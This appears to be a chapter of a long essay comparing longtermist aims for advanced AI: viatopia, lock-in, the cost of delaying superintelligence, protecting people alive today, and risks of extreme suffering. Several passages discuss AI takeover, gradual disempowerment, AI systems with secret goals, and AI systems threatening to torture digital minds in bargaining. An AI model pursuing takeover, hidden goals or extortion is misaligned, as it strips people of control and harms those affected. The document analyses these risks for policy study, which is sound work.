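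These dangers can look alike from the outside but be bad for different reasons. The table classifies three cases that lie near the boundaries.

| Case | Existential catastrophe? | Lock-in? | Injustice to people now alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benevolent dictator | Only if most of the future's potential value is lost | Yes, if her control or her policies become permanent | Yes, on democratic grounds |
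| A rich population with no political influence | Depends on what those in control do with everything else | Yes, if people have no realistic way to regain influence | Yes, unless they gave it up freely |
| A willing handover to AI | Not if the AI systems use the future well | Yes, if people can't reverse it | Not to those who understood and agreed, but perhaps to the rest |

Suppose a woman takes over the world with loyal military AI systems and then governs generously. Everyone is healthy and rich, and she never punishes her critics. If futures in which we survive are worth on average a tenth of the best feasible one, as in MacAskill's illustration, and hers is worth 8 per cent of the best, she has made the future a fifth worse than expected. That is a large loss, but most of the expected value remains. If she has excellent values, the future may even be better than it would have been without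 her. A longtermist could therefore welcome her rule while a democrat condemned it. The democrat objects that nobody agreed to be ruled by her and nobody can remove her, which is true from her first day in power, however long she stays.

In the next case, people are rich but have no influence over what their society does. Hadshar allows that extreme power concentration could produce such a world, and so could gradual disempowerment, if AI systems made every important decision but still provided for people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Citizens of a rich oil monarchy would usually not meet the second condition, since they might still win a constitution. Disempowerment might be permanent if people could not strike or fight and their votes changed nothing.

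Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on how much value people could have created with the resources they don't control. In Davidson's scenario, the systems keep more than 99 per cent of resources for purposes that are worthless to humans. If value grows in proportion to resources, humanity loses more than 99 per cent of the value it could have created, even though everyone alive is comfortable. If value reaches its maximum with few resources, a comfortable human society might come close to that maximum with what remains. People alive today could still complain that someone took away their influence, however well they lived.

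In the last case, humans willingly hand control to AI systems. Davidson points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control if the systems are aligned and better at governing. Suppose everyone understands the proposal and agrees to a ten-year trial, after which they can take power back. If the systems govern well and would step down, this is neither a catastrophe nor a lock-in, and it wrongs nobody. It also isn't an AI takeover, because it doesn't happen against human wishes.

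But people may not get to make the decision all at once. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes them voluntarily giving AI more and more power in a vicious cycle, and predicts that humans probably wouldn't survive for long afterwards. A company might have good reasons for each job it automates, and a government for each decision it delegates, without anyone having agreed to the final outcome. People who agreed because their AI advisers had misled them wouldn't have given meaningful consent. And if 60 per cent voted for a permanent handover, the other 40 per cent would lose their say against their will, and so would everyone born afterwards. A right to take power back would answer much of this objection, but only if people could still govern themselves when they used it.

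## Aiming for a society able to choose its future well

People who keep the right to reverse a bad decision also need the knowledge, time and institutions to make a better one. MacAskill proposes aiming for a society that has these things, without deciding in advance how it should use them. He calls this a viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life.

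MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, adds a numerical test. A society is a viatopia if the expected value of its future is at least half the value of the best feasible future. In his illustration for Surviving and Flourishing, today's society scores 8 per cent, so a viatopia's future would have more than six times the expected value of ours. If near-best futures are worth 90 per cent of the best feasible one and all others average 5 per cent, a viatopia would need about a 53 per cent chance of reaching a near-best future.

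The definition doesn't describe what life in a viatopia would be like, so MacAskill offers a provisional list of features. Some of them would help a society whatever its goals were. These include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He bases these on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want.

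The other features he describes concern how people make choices. Many different futures should remain possible, and many moral views should be able to develop. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win over time, and collective decisions should give people as much of what they value as possible. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that people can lock in a method for making decisions that itself allows experiment and change. This could keep options open even when institutions are hard to overturn. His example is the convention that drafted the United States Constitution, where about 40 people debated for three months and agreed on a set of procedures. But even an open-ended method can do lasting harm if it excludes people. Those procedures gave enslaved people no vote, and slavery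 ended only after a civil war.

### Neither a blueprint nor a list of repairs

MacAskill contrasts his proposal with utopianism, the view that we should work out what an ideal society looks like and aim directly for it. He objects that people have often been confident about this since Plato's *Republic*, and their descendants have found the results appalling. A utopian today might build a superintelligence designed to follow classical utilitarianism and give it control of the world. If the theory were wrong, nobody could correct the mistake.

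Protopianism, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, is the view that we should do without a grand vision and solve the most urgent problems one at a time. The philosopher Karl Popper earlier called this "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill sees a lot of merit in it, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and protopianism gives no way to rank them. For example, faster AI development might cure diseases sooner but leave less time to prevent a permanent dictatorship. Someone who deals only with evident problems may choose faster development for the sake of the cures.

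Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that an AI that might soon kill everyone is also an urgent problem. A protopian could therefore support a slowdown. The two views differ more clearly over dangers that hurt nobody at first, such as a popular treaty that no later generation can amend.

David Mathers, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. If they aren't, changing the target gains nothing. MacAskill would presumably answer that lost travellers can see that they should climb to higher ground before they know which way to go. That is convincing for some features, such as avoiding nuclear war, which helps almost any plan for the future. It is less convincing for features that we would need experience to judge. We know that education helps teenagers because millions of them have grown up, but no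 society has yet lived through the arrival of superintelligence.

People could also combine these approaches. Charbel Raphael suggests local experiments with different visions of a good society, a budget for solving pressing problems one by one, and viatopia as a shared long-term goal. He thinks the shared goal would be the hardest part, because common values usually develop through history rather than by design.

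### Related proposals

One form that viatopia could take is the "long reflection", which Ord and MacAskill promoted earlier. This is a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and people debate what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill no longer assumes that the period must be long, because superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. A viatopia might also involve little central debate, as in the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", where communities pursue their own ideals, people can leave whenever they like, and no community can impose its ideal on another.

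Another proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would base the future on what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* describes it as an attempt to extrapolate humanity's idealised consensus. In a long reflection, by contrast, people would do the thinking themselves and could reject the result.

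Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, focus on events instead of a state of society. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a free world's future has an expected value of 100, and a totalitarian regime takes over. If people have a one-in-twenty chance of escaping and regaining that future, and the future is otherwise worth nothing, expected value falls from 100 to 5. If the regime then makes escape impossible, expected value falls from 5 to 0, which is a second catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that causes such a rise an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". They think the origin of life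 was probably an existential eucatastrophe.

Reaching viatopia from where we are now would be a eucatastrophe, since it would multiply the future's expected value several times. But escaping the regime might lead only to an ordinary democracy with mediocre prospects, which would not be viatopia. Existential hope therefore covers any very large improvement, while a society is a viatopia only if its prospects are good enough.

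Cotton-Barratt's later proposal, "good reflective governance", is closer to viatopia. It means entrusting the future to a decision-making process good enough to work out what matters and correct its own errors. *Beyond Maxipok* argues that such a process would tend to last, because good decision-makers would want their successors to be at least as good. Extinction is also permanent, so people today might influence two lasting outcomes. Good reflective governance would therefore supplement Maxipok, with people trying both to avoid catastrophe and to make good governance more likely.

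Unlike the long reflection, this process needn't be a separate stage of history, since people might keep reflecting forever as new questions arise. The proposal also depends more on moral convergence than MacAskill's does, because Cotton-Barratt mostly expects good processes to reach similar conclusions, whereas MacAskill places more hope in bargains between people who still disagree.

*Beyond Maxipok* warns against choosing a particular system of governance in roughly the next twenty years, because nobody knows what a good one requires. A dictatorship might reflect carefully and last for ever, yet miss what is valuable. Cotton-Barratt worries more about leaving out something essential than about including too much, since good reflection could discard what isn't needed. Until people know more, he favours broad improvements such as more cooperation and a stronger concern for truth.

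### Trying the target on two policies

Suppose the funder could support a campaign for an expiry date on a treaty about resources in space. The expiry date would do very little to keep options open if the treaty lets countries make claims that outlast it. If the treaty instead bans claims for thirty years, everyone can reconsider when the ban ends, but the country with the most spacecraft could then take the most territory. Rivals who foresaw this might spend the thirty years building fleets, which would make war more likely.

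The countries could instead agree that the ban continues until they adopt a replacement. That would remove the race to be ready on the day the ban expires, but any country that likes the ban could then block settlement indefinitely. The goal of viatopia therefore doesn't clearly favour or rule out expiry dates. It is a reason to ask whether countries that are weak today could still change the terms in thirty years, and whether anyone would by then have made a claim that others couldn't undo. Observers could check both, though the results wouldn't show that people would choose well. The same is true of checking whether governments had used the time to learn anything relevant, such as whether digital minds can suffer.

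The funder could also support training AI systems to help people reason about ethics. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill says he wants AI systems to help users reflect on their values and consider how their choices affect others, without promoting a particular moral view. Wiblin thought many people would find it creepy if an assistant weighed their requests against its own plan to improve them, and that they might accept such influence only from developers who shared their values. MacAskill replied that some nudges would leave users better off by their own standards, but he acknowledged that only a few people, even at the leading companies, now decide these systems' character.

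Researchers could test whether such an assistant helps people think or just changes their minds. They could randomly assign people to assistants from different developers, have them discuss the same moral questions for a year, and compare their conclusions. If people's conclusions mostly matched their assistant's leanings, the assistants would be steering them. In the experiment by Lyu, Kim and colleagues, two chatbots that argued for opposing moral theories moved people's views in different directions. If everyone reached similar conclusions, people might have found better arguments, or the developers might all have trained the same bias into their assistants. So the researchers should also check whether people could explain, without help, the best case against their own view.

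Even then, someone would have to judge which explanations were good. Wei Dai, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, objected that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He thinks AI will probably make this worse, or at least not improve it enough, and that solving the problem would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that convinces everyone. That would be very hard to achieve, but even without it, an assistant could point out factual errors and contradictions, which people with different moral views can often recognise. It couldn't do much about a fanatic whose beliefs were consistent.

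### Whether the idea is too vague

Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was vacuous, since it seems obvious that reaching a very good future requires getting into a position to reach one. MacAskill agreed that it wasn't "the most substantive thing" and described it as a framework for organising thought. He thinks it still rules out some popular plans, such as handing the world to a utilitarian AI or developing AI as fast as possible for its immediate benefits.

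He also thinks it favours spreading power widely. Mathers had noticed that the January essay did not mention concentrated power or wealth, but a month later MacAskill put the distribution of power first in his questions about what a viatopia should be like. Many people who worry about existential risk would prefer a few actors, or even one, to guide the world through a dangerous period. MacAskill replies that any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views, even after reflection.

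This dispute, like the Strong World Government case, depends on whether the extra safety outweighs the damage to surviving futures. MacAskill expects a great deal of damage, but someone who expected little could call a single government a step towards viatopia. The definition of viatopia clarifies the disagreement, but resolving it would require evidence about how rulers behave.

### Who gains from waiting

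Keeping options open can favour people who already hold power. Suppose a group owns a tenth of the world's wealth, and its wealth grows by 8 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 5 per cent. If society waits fifty years to make a decision, the group will by then own about 31 per cent, and its view may be the only one that can still prevail, even though the debate is formally open.

A commenter, Simon, suggested that well-regulated markets might be the best route to viatopia because they let a good future emerge without anyone designing it. Ord replied that even a perfectly efficient market can leave billions of people in poverty. Efficiency means only that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off, so a good result may first require a massive transfer of wealth. Simon agreed that redistribution was important. Distribution also matters during a period of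 reflection. To keep options open for everyone, people would have to limit gains in power during that period, for example through taxes or a ban on permanent claims in space. Deciding everything now would not help the weak either, because today's powerful people would make most of the decisions.

### If people never agree

MacAskill is very unsure how far reflection would lead people to agree, so he relies on trade between people with different values. He calls extortion his biggest worry about a world of widely shared power and trade. For example, if people who object to animal suffering paid farmers to end factory farming, others could open cruel farms just to collect the payment.

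Reflection could also undo moral progress. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether today's moral views might result from good luck, in which case another thousand years of change could make them worse. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. Some of those forces, such as propaganda, push people away from the truth, so his reply supports reflection only under good conditions.

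A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that a society should never treat any answer as final and should aim for viatopia "all the way down". Such a society would avoid committing to a vision that only seems excellent. Bostrom's argument about delay implies that even waiting a thousand years would lose relatively little. But never acting on provisional answers would lose nearly everything, so the society would have to settle some planets and create some new people while still in doubt.

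### Enforcing the wait and dealing with rivals

A pause before irreversible decisions needs an enforcer, which might refuse to give up its power afterwards. MacAskill prefers that a coalition of democracies, rather than any single country, build superintelligence, because one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together. The same reasoning might apply to enforcement. If five democracies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of turning authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be one in 100,000. But the chance of at least one doing so would be 41 per cent, so the coalition would have to be able to survive a hostile member. AI-enabled coups could also spread between countries, in which case the risks would not be independent.

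*Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that most people are content once their main needs are met, so the wealth that advanced AI creates could make them willing to accept safeguards and limits during the wait. This is less likely to work on companies and governments competing for first place, because no amount of wealth can put all of them first.

Several readers of MacAskill's essay raised this problem. One asked how AI companies and the people they affect could agree before irreversible changes began. Another objected to his talk of what "we" should do, arguing that most people are unable or unwilling to hold such a discussion and the rest rarely agree. *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* describes a kind of race to have a good process steering the future before a bad one takes over. If only careful countries and companies wait, they may lose that race.

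Tristan Katz argued that the priority should be to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe, and that anyone offering a hopeful vision should say so clearly. Jonas Hallgren replied that this depends on whether anyone can stop or slow its development, and that people find it easier to act on a positive goal than on a prohibition. MacAskill doubts that campaigning for an international pause is the best use of effort. He prefers measures that take less effort, such as demanding strong evidence that an AI system follows its stated principles and has no secret goals.

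But MacAskill does support preparing for a pause. Governments could keep track of how many advanced chips exist, and he imagines the United States and China taking an agreed number to Switzerland and destroying them together. Wiblin suggested it might be easier to prepare a way to check that neither side was starting a dangerous training run. MacAskill thought this could be harder, because inspectors might need a mechanism on each chip to show whether it was training a new model or running an existing one. Rivals would more readily accept a pause of a few months than one of a century, and AI might do enough thinking in those months. But people would then have only that time to check the AI's reasoning before making irreversible choices.

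## Protecting people alive today and preventing extreme suffering

Even if a pause in AI development lasts only a few months, some people may die during it of diseases that advanced AI could have cured. A longtermist can treat so short a delay as negligible in a future of billions of years, but someone who wants to protect people alive today has to count those deaths. They also have a very good reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, though, since it could kill everyone they are trying to protect.

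### The case without future generations

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, complained that people who worried about AI catastrophe kept starting their arguments with the moral importance of people in the year 30,000. He thought it would be simpler and more effective to tell people under about 50 that badly aligned AI might kill them and everyone they know. He relied on a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052.

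Alexander also thought that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would rarely disagree about what to do. To make them disagree, he had to imagine a guaranteed way to lift a billion people out of poverty, which nobody has, and compare it with a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would choose the chance of preventing the war, because of everyone who would otherwise never be born.

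Governments already have a method for pricing small risks of death. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley apply it to global catastrophes in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024). They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade. Shulman and Thornley assume that any of them would kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. On these assumptions, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

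This estimate probably overstates the danger from AI, because Ord's 10 per cent covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including takeovers that leave most people alive. But even if we leave out AI, the average American's risk is a little under half of 1 per cent, more than three times the risk from cars.

Shulman and Thornley then propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, such as better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that together these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7 per cent a year,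 which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the benefit to them alone would exceed the cost. With less cautious assumptions, the total benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the measures would fail the cautious version of the test. AI safety spending is a small part of the total cost, at up to $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, it would pay for itself if it prevented a catastrophe in one world out of 65,000.

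The pandemic measures can be justified without forecasts of unprecedented disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth about $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost.

Shulman and Thornley also think governments should spend no more than this kind of analysis supports. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming harm might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove that government. They expect spending beyond the supported level to reduce existential risk only slightly, because the most effective measures are already worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

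### Extinction and near-extinction

If we count only people alive today, a pandemic that killed everyone would be about 1 per cent worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people. A longtermist who expected the survivors to rebuild civilisation might think extinction thousands of times worse.

In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction without prompting. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. People may therefore care more about the distant future than their unprompted answers suggest, though the survey didn't require them to give anything up.

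The difference affects which spending each aim justifies. A well-stocked refuge might let a few thousand people restart civilisation, but it would save almost none of the people alive when disaster struck. Nuclear war is a much greater threat to people alive today than to the long-term future. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 per cent. Shulman and Thornley would allow longtermists to persuade their fellow citizens to pay for refuges voluntarily. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

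### The cost of delay

MacAskill replied to Alexander that people who learned how important AI was, but weren't longtermists, might decide to speed it up. Aligned AI could give them enormously long and happy lives, and they might think that worth the risk.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out when building superintelligence would be worth the risk. The paper counts only people who already exist, unlike his 2003 argument for accepting delays of millions of years. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

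His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

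These limits apply when the only choices are launching now or never launching. Waiting may be better than either if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the delay that maximises life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
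| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely falls, people die during the wait without gaining much safety. The best delay also depends on how people value their later years. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

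The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes that one in forty people dies every year, so that people live 40 more years on average. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, because many people are young and will probably die decades from now. In some cases, realistic death rates make the best delay much longer. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to roughly nine years, though that is still very short by longtermist standards.

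Bostrom also considers what happens if safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. In many cases it is then best to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On one set of his assumptions, if AGI would normally be ten years away and the risk today is 20 per cent, it would be best to build it immediately if possible, then wait 1.3 years. He adds that a badly managed pause could backfire, for example by pushing the work into secret military programmes.

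People now alive would also disagree about the timing. Someone old or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy young person has time to wait. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to a society's worst-off members favours launching earlier. He rejects the idea that extra years of life matter much less after about seventy, which would favour waiting. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

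In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has less to lose from an early launch than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In the discussion of the paper, Kulveit objected that counting years of healthy life leaves out much of what people alive today want. They may want their children to be happy, or the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he had examined one moral view, which could be part of a more plausible one, and didn't endorse it as the whole truth.

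Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. This is only partly right. In the simplest model, a gamble on 1,400 years of life is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 1 in 35, and no medieval alchemist had a method that good. But a generation with a 1 in 30 chance should, on this view, have taken it, even though humanity would almost certainly have ended. Many people would find that monstrous, which suggests that they care about more than the people already alive.

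Self-interest could also weaken the benefits of safety research. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks than is best for humanity. If a new safety technique makes them willing to launch years earlier, spreading it could increase the chance of catastrophe.

### Present harms and present power

Some critics think talk of superintelligence gets in the way of protecting people alive today. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of AI and automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously, but object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, because no violation of rights today could ever outweigh the result. They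 add that the probabilities come from polling experts about something that has never happened, so the calculations look much more precise than they are.

They also argue that a focus on extinction can benefit AI companies. A company can fund research on extinction without losing money, because either the danger never arrives or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. But rules about discrimination, working conditions or data centres' water use would cost it money now. Loi and colleagues would rather investigate such harms and assess how AI systems affect people's rights. For example, AlgorithmWatch checked chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland and found that the safeguards often failed to recognise regional candidates. Karpf's *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* argues more harshly that a focus on existential risk gives people an excuse to ignore inequality,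 racism and sexism.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two existential risk researchers, raised a related worry in *Democratising Risk* (2021), that their field had tied a subject that concerns everyone to an unrepresentative moral outlook, which combines longtermism with hopes for a technological utopia. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be, and they wanted the public to have more say over what to do.

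Shulman and Thornley's calculation avoids part of this criticism because it gives no weight to unborn generations and uses a method that governments apply to ordinary safety rules. People who object to putting a price on rights may still reject it, and most of its probabilities are judgements. Loi and colleagues also rely on judgement when they suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against threats to civilisation. They call this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but there is no record of past cases from which to measure either probability.

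The argument about profits applies to companies that pay for safety research while building as fast as they can. It doesn't apply to the petition for a ban on superintelligence, which would cost those companies a great deal. The petition's supporters also don't treat superintelligence as inevitable, although Loi and colleagues say many people in the debate do. The critics and many longtermists now agree more about power than they used to. Respondents to MacAskill's survey ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, though they were probably thinking more of future coups than of the current influence of companies and their funders. That influence deserves scrutiny even if the funders are right about extinction. Loi and colleagues describe how Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had directed $336 million to AI safety research, paid for a fellow in the office of a senator who then helped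 lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

### Risks of extreme suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, works to prevent s-risks, meaning suffering on an unprecedented scale. Such suffering and human extinction could each occur without the other, and the suffering could occur without any human deaths.

People who work on s-risks usually name three possible causes. AI systems with different goals might threaten one another and sometimes carry out their threats. Companies might run huge numbers of digital minds without knowing or caring that they suffer, much as farms raise animals. A ruler who could never lose power might be a sadist, or a fanatic who believes unbelievers deserve endless punishment.

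The Center's current work mostly concerns AI systems themselves. Its *About us* statement lists harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them as its priorities. One such propensity might be vindictiveness, which would make a system more likely to carry out a threat when it gained nothing by doing so. The Center's research agendas include one on model personas (the characters that language models take on) and another on "safe Pareto improvements". Such improvements are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party at least as well off as before, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

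For example, suppose system A threatens to torture a million digital minds unless system B, which cares about them, hands over some territory. B gives in four times out of five, and the fifth time A carries out the threat. B's designers could have built it to react to the destruction of a certain worthless crystal exactly as it reacts to torture. A could then threaten the crystal and gain as much territory as before, but when B refused, nobody would suffer. This works only if A believes that B really cares about the crystal, and if A has no reason of its own to prefer torture. The designers would also have to make sure that B didn't become easier to threaten.

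### Ranking cooperation above survival

Someone who gives suffering extra weight may care more about such bargaining than about extinction. Suppose that a future in which humanity survives normally contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. If AI systems fight a terrible conflict, it contains no happiness and 200 units of suffering. One project lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Another, at the same cost, lowers the chance of the conflict by a hundredth of a point. If w is the number of units of happiness that it takes to make up for one unit of suffering, the projects are worth

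extinction: 0.001 × (100 − 5w)

cooperation: 0.0001 × (100 + 195w).

If w is 1, preventing extinction does about three times as much good as the cooperation project. The two projects are equally good when w is about 3.7. If w is 10, the top of MacAskill's range, the cooperation project does about four times as much good as preventing extinction. If w is 20, the suffering in an ordinary future cancels out the happiness, so preventing extinction has no long-term value, though it would still save everyone now alive.

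Alignment can make an AI system a target for threats. A ruthless rival could blackmail a system that shares human values by threatening to torture minds it cares about, whereas the threat wouldn't work on a system that was indifferent to them. This doesn't make alignment a bad idea, since a misaligned system might cause suffering itself, but work against takeover may not reduce s-risks. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center planned to study the same problem under the name "strategic readiness", which means research into when and how an intervention robustly reduces s-risk.

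One objection is that such outcomes are very unlikely, because hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake and two very intelligent systems would both do better by making a deal than by fighting. But people start wars that leave both sides worse off, often because neither knows how far the other will go or trusts it to keep an agreement. AI systems might solve these problems by inspecting each other's code, or make them worse by committing themselves to threats faster than anyone could respond. Factory farming is stronger evidence that s-risks are possible, because it causes suffering on an enormous scale even though few of the people who pay for it want animals to suffer.

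The probability matters a lot even to people who give suffering extra weight. If the conflict were so unlikely that the cooperation project could lower its chance by only a thousandth of a point, that project would come first only if w were above 14. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably, so Loi and colleagues' complaint about false precision applies even more strongly to s-risks than to extinction.

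Giving suffering extra weight is also controversial. Many people would refuse to endure an hour of the worst torture in exchange for several hours of the greatest joy they have known, which suggests that the worst suffering counts for more. But this may only show that human pain can be more intense than human joy. If other minds could feel joy as intense as the worst pain, an hour of one might deserve as much weight as an hour of the other. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how good things can be, but not to how bad they can be, could put s-risks first without giving suffering extra weight in ordinary cases.

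The strongest form of the view holds that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. This implies that a painless end to all life would be better than any future containing a single case of extreme suffering, which most people reject. The Center describes reducing involuntary suffering as its primary ethical focus, but that doesn't commit it to this conclusion, because a person can prioritize preventing torture and still think it wrong to kill people who want to live.

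## How the aim changes what work comes first

Someone who cares most about preventing torture and someone who cares most about human survival might both tell the funder to hire an alignment researcher, but disagree about whether to hire a space lawyer. The tables below compare what six aims imply for eight kinds of work. In the tables, "AI character" means the dispositions, such as honesty or obedience, that shape how an AI system handles ethically important choices. "AI tools for decisions" means systems that help people forecast, check claims or negotiate. Viatopia and better surviving futures share a column because people with those aims would mostly agree.

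| Work | Avoid existential catastrophe | Improve surviving futures | Prevent harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strongly: a takeover could destroy most of the future's value | Yes, but aligned AI can still serve bad goals | Mixed: it stops AI systems fixing their own goals, but gives rulers reliable enforcers |
| Biosecurity | Yes: an engineered disease could cause extinction | Weakly: it saves futures without improving them | Weakly: it removes one reason for a permanent world government |
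| Preventing coups | Yes, if tyranny would destroy most of the future's value | Strongly: dictators tend to have bad values | Strongly: AI could keep a dictator in power for good |
| AI character | Yes: honest, cautious systems are less likely to seize power | Strongly: AI advice will shape major decisions | Yes: systems could refuse to make a regime permanent |
| AI tools for decisions | Yes: people could spot dangers sooner | Strongly: people could reason better about what is good | Yes: people could foresee which choices they can't undo |
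| Digital minds | Weakly, unless mistreating them would destroy most of the future's value | Strongly: most future minds may be digital | Strongly: early laws may last |
| Space governance | Weakly: it addresses few near-term dangers | Strongly: nearly all resources are in space | Strongly: the first claims may be permanent |
| Slowing AI | Yes, unless a less careful rival takes the lead | Yes, if people use the time well | Yes, if whoever enforces the delay gives up power afterwards |

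| Work | Keep power widely shared | Protect people alive today | Prevent extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Mixed: it prevents rule by AI, but obedient AI could serve a coup | Strongly: a takeover could kill billions | Mixed: aligned AI is less likely to cause suffering, but easier to threaten |
| Biosecurity | Weakly: it removes one excuse for emergency rule | Strongly: even ordinary pandemics justify it | Weakly: a pandemic is not an s-risk |
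| Preventing coups | Strongly: a coup removes everyone else's say | Yes: unchecked rulers have killed millions | Strongly: a sadist could rule for ever |
| AI character | Strongly: systems could refuse illegal orders | Yes: systems could refuse to help make weapons | Strongly: systems could be less vindictive |
| AI tools for decisions | Yes, if everyone has them | Yes: governments could handle crises better | Yes: rivals could find bargains instead of making threats |
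| Digital minds | Mixed: rights limit their owners' power, but copies could outvote humans | Weakly, if only humans count | Strongly: huge numbers of them could suffer |
| Space governance | Yes: it could stop the first to arrive taking everything | Hardly at all | Yes: it could limit where anyone can cause suffering unseen |
| Slowing AI | Mixed: institutions could adapt, but someone must enforce the delay | Mixed: less danger, but later cures | Yes, if researchers use the time to study conflict between AI systems |

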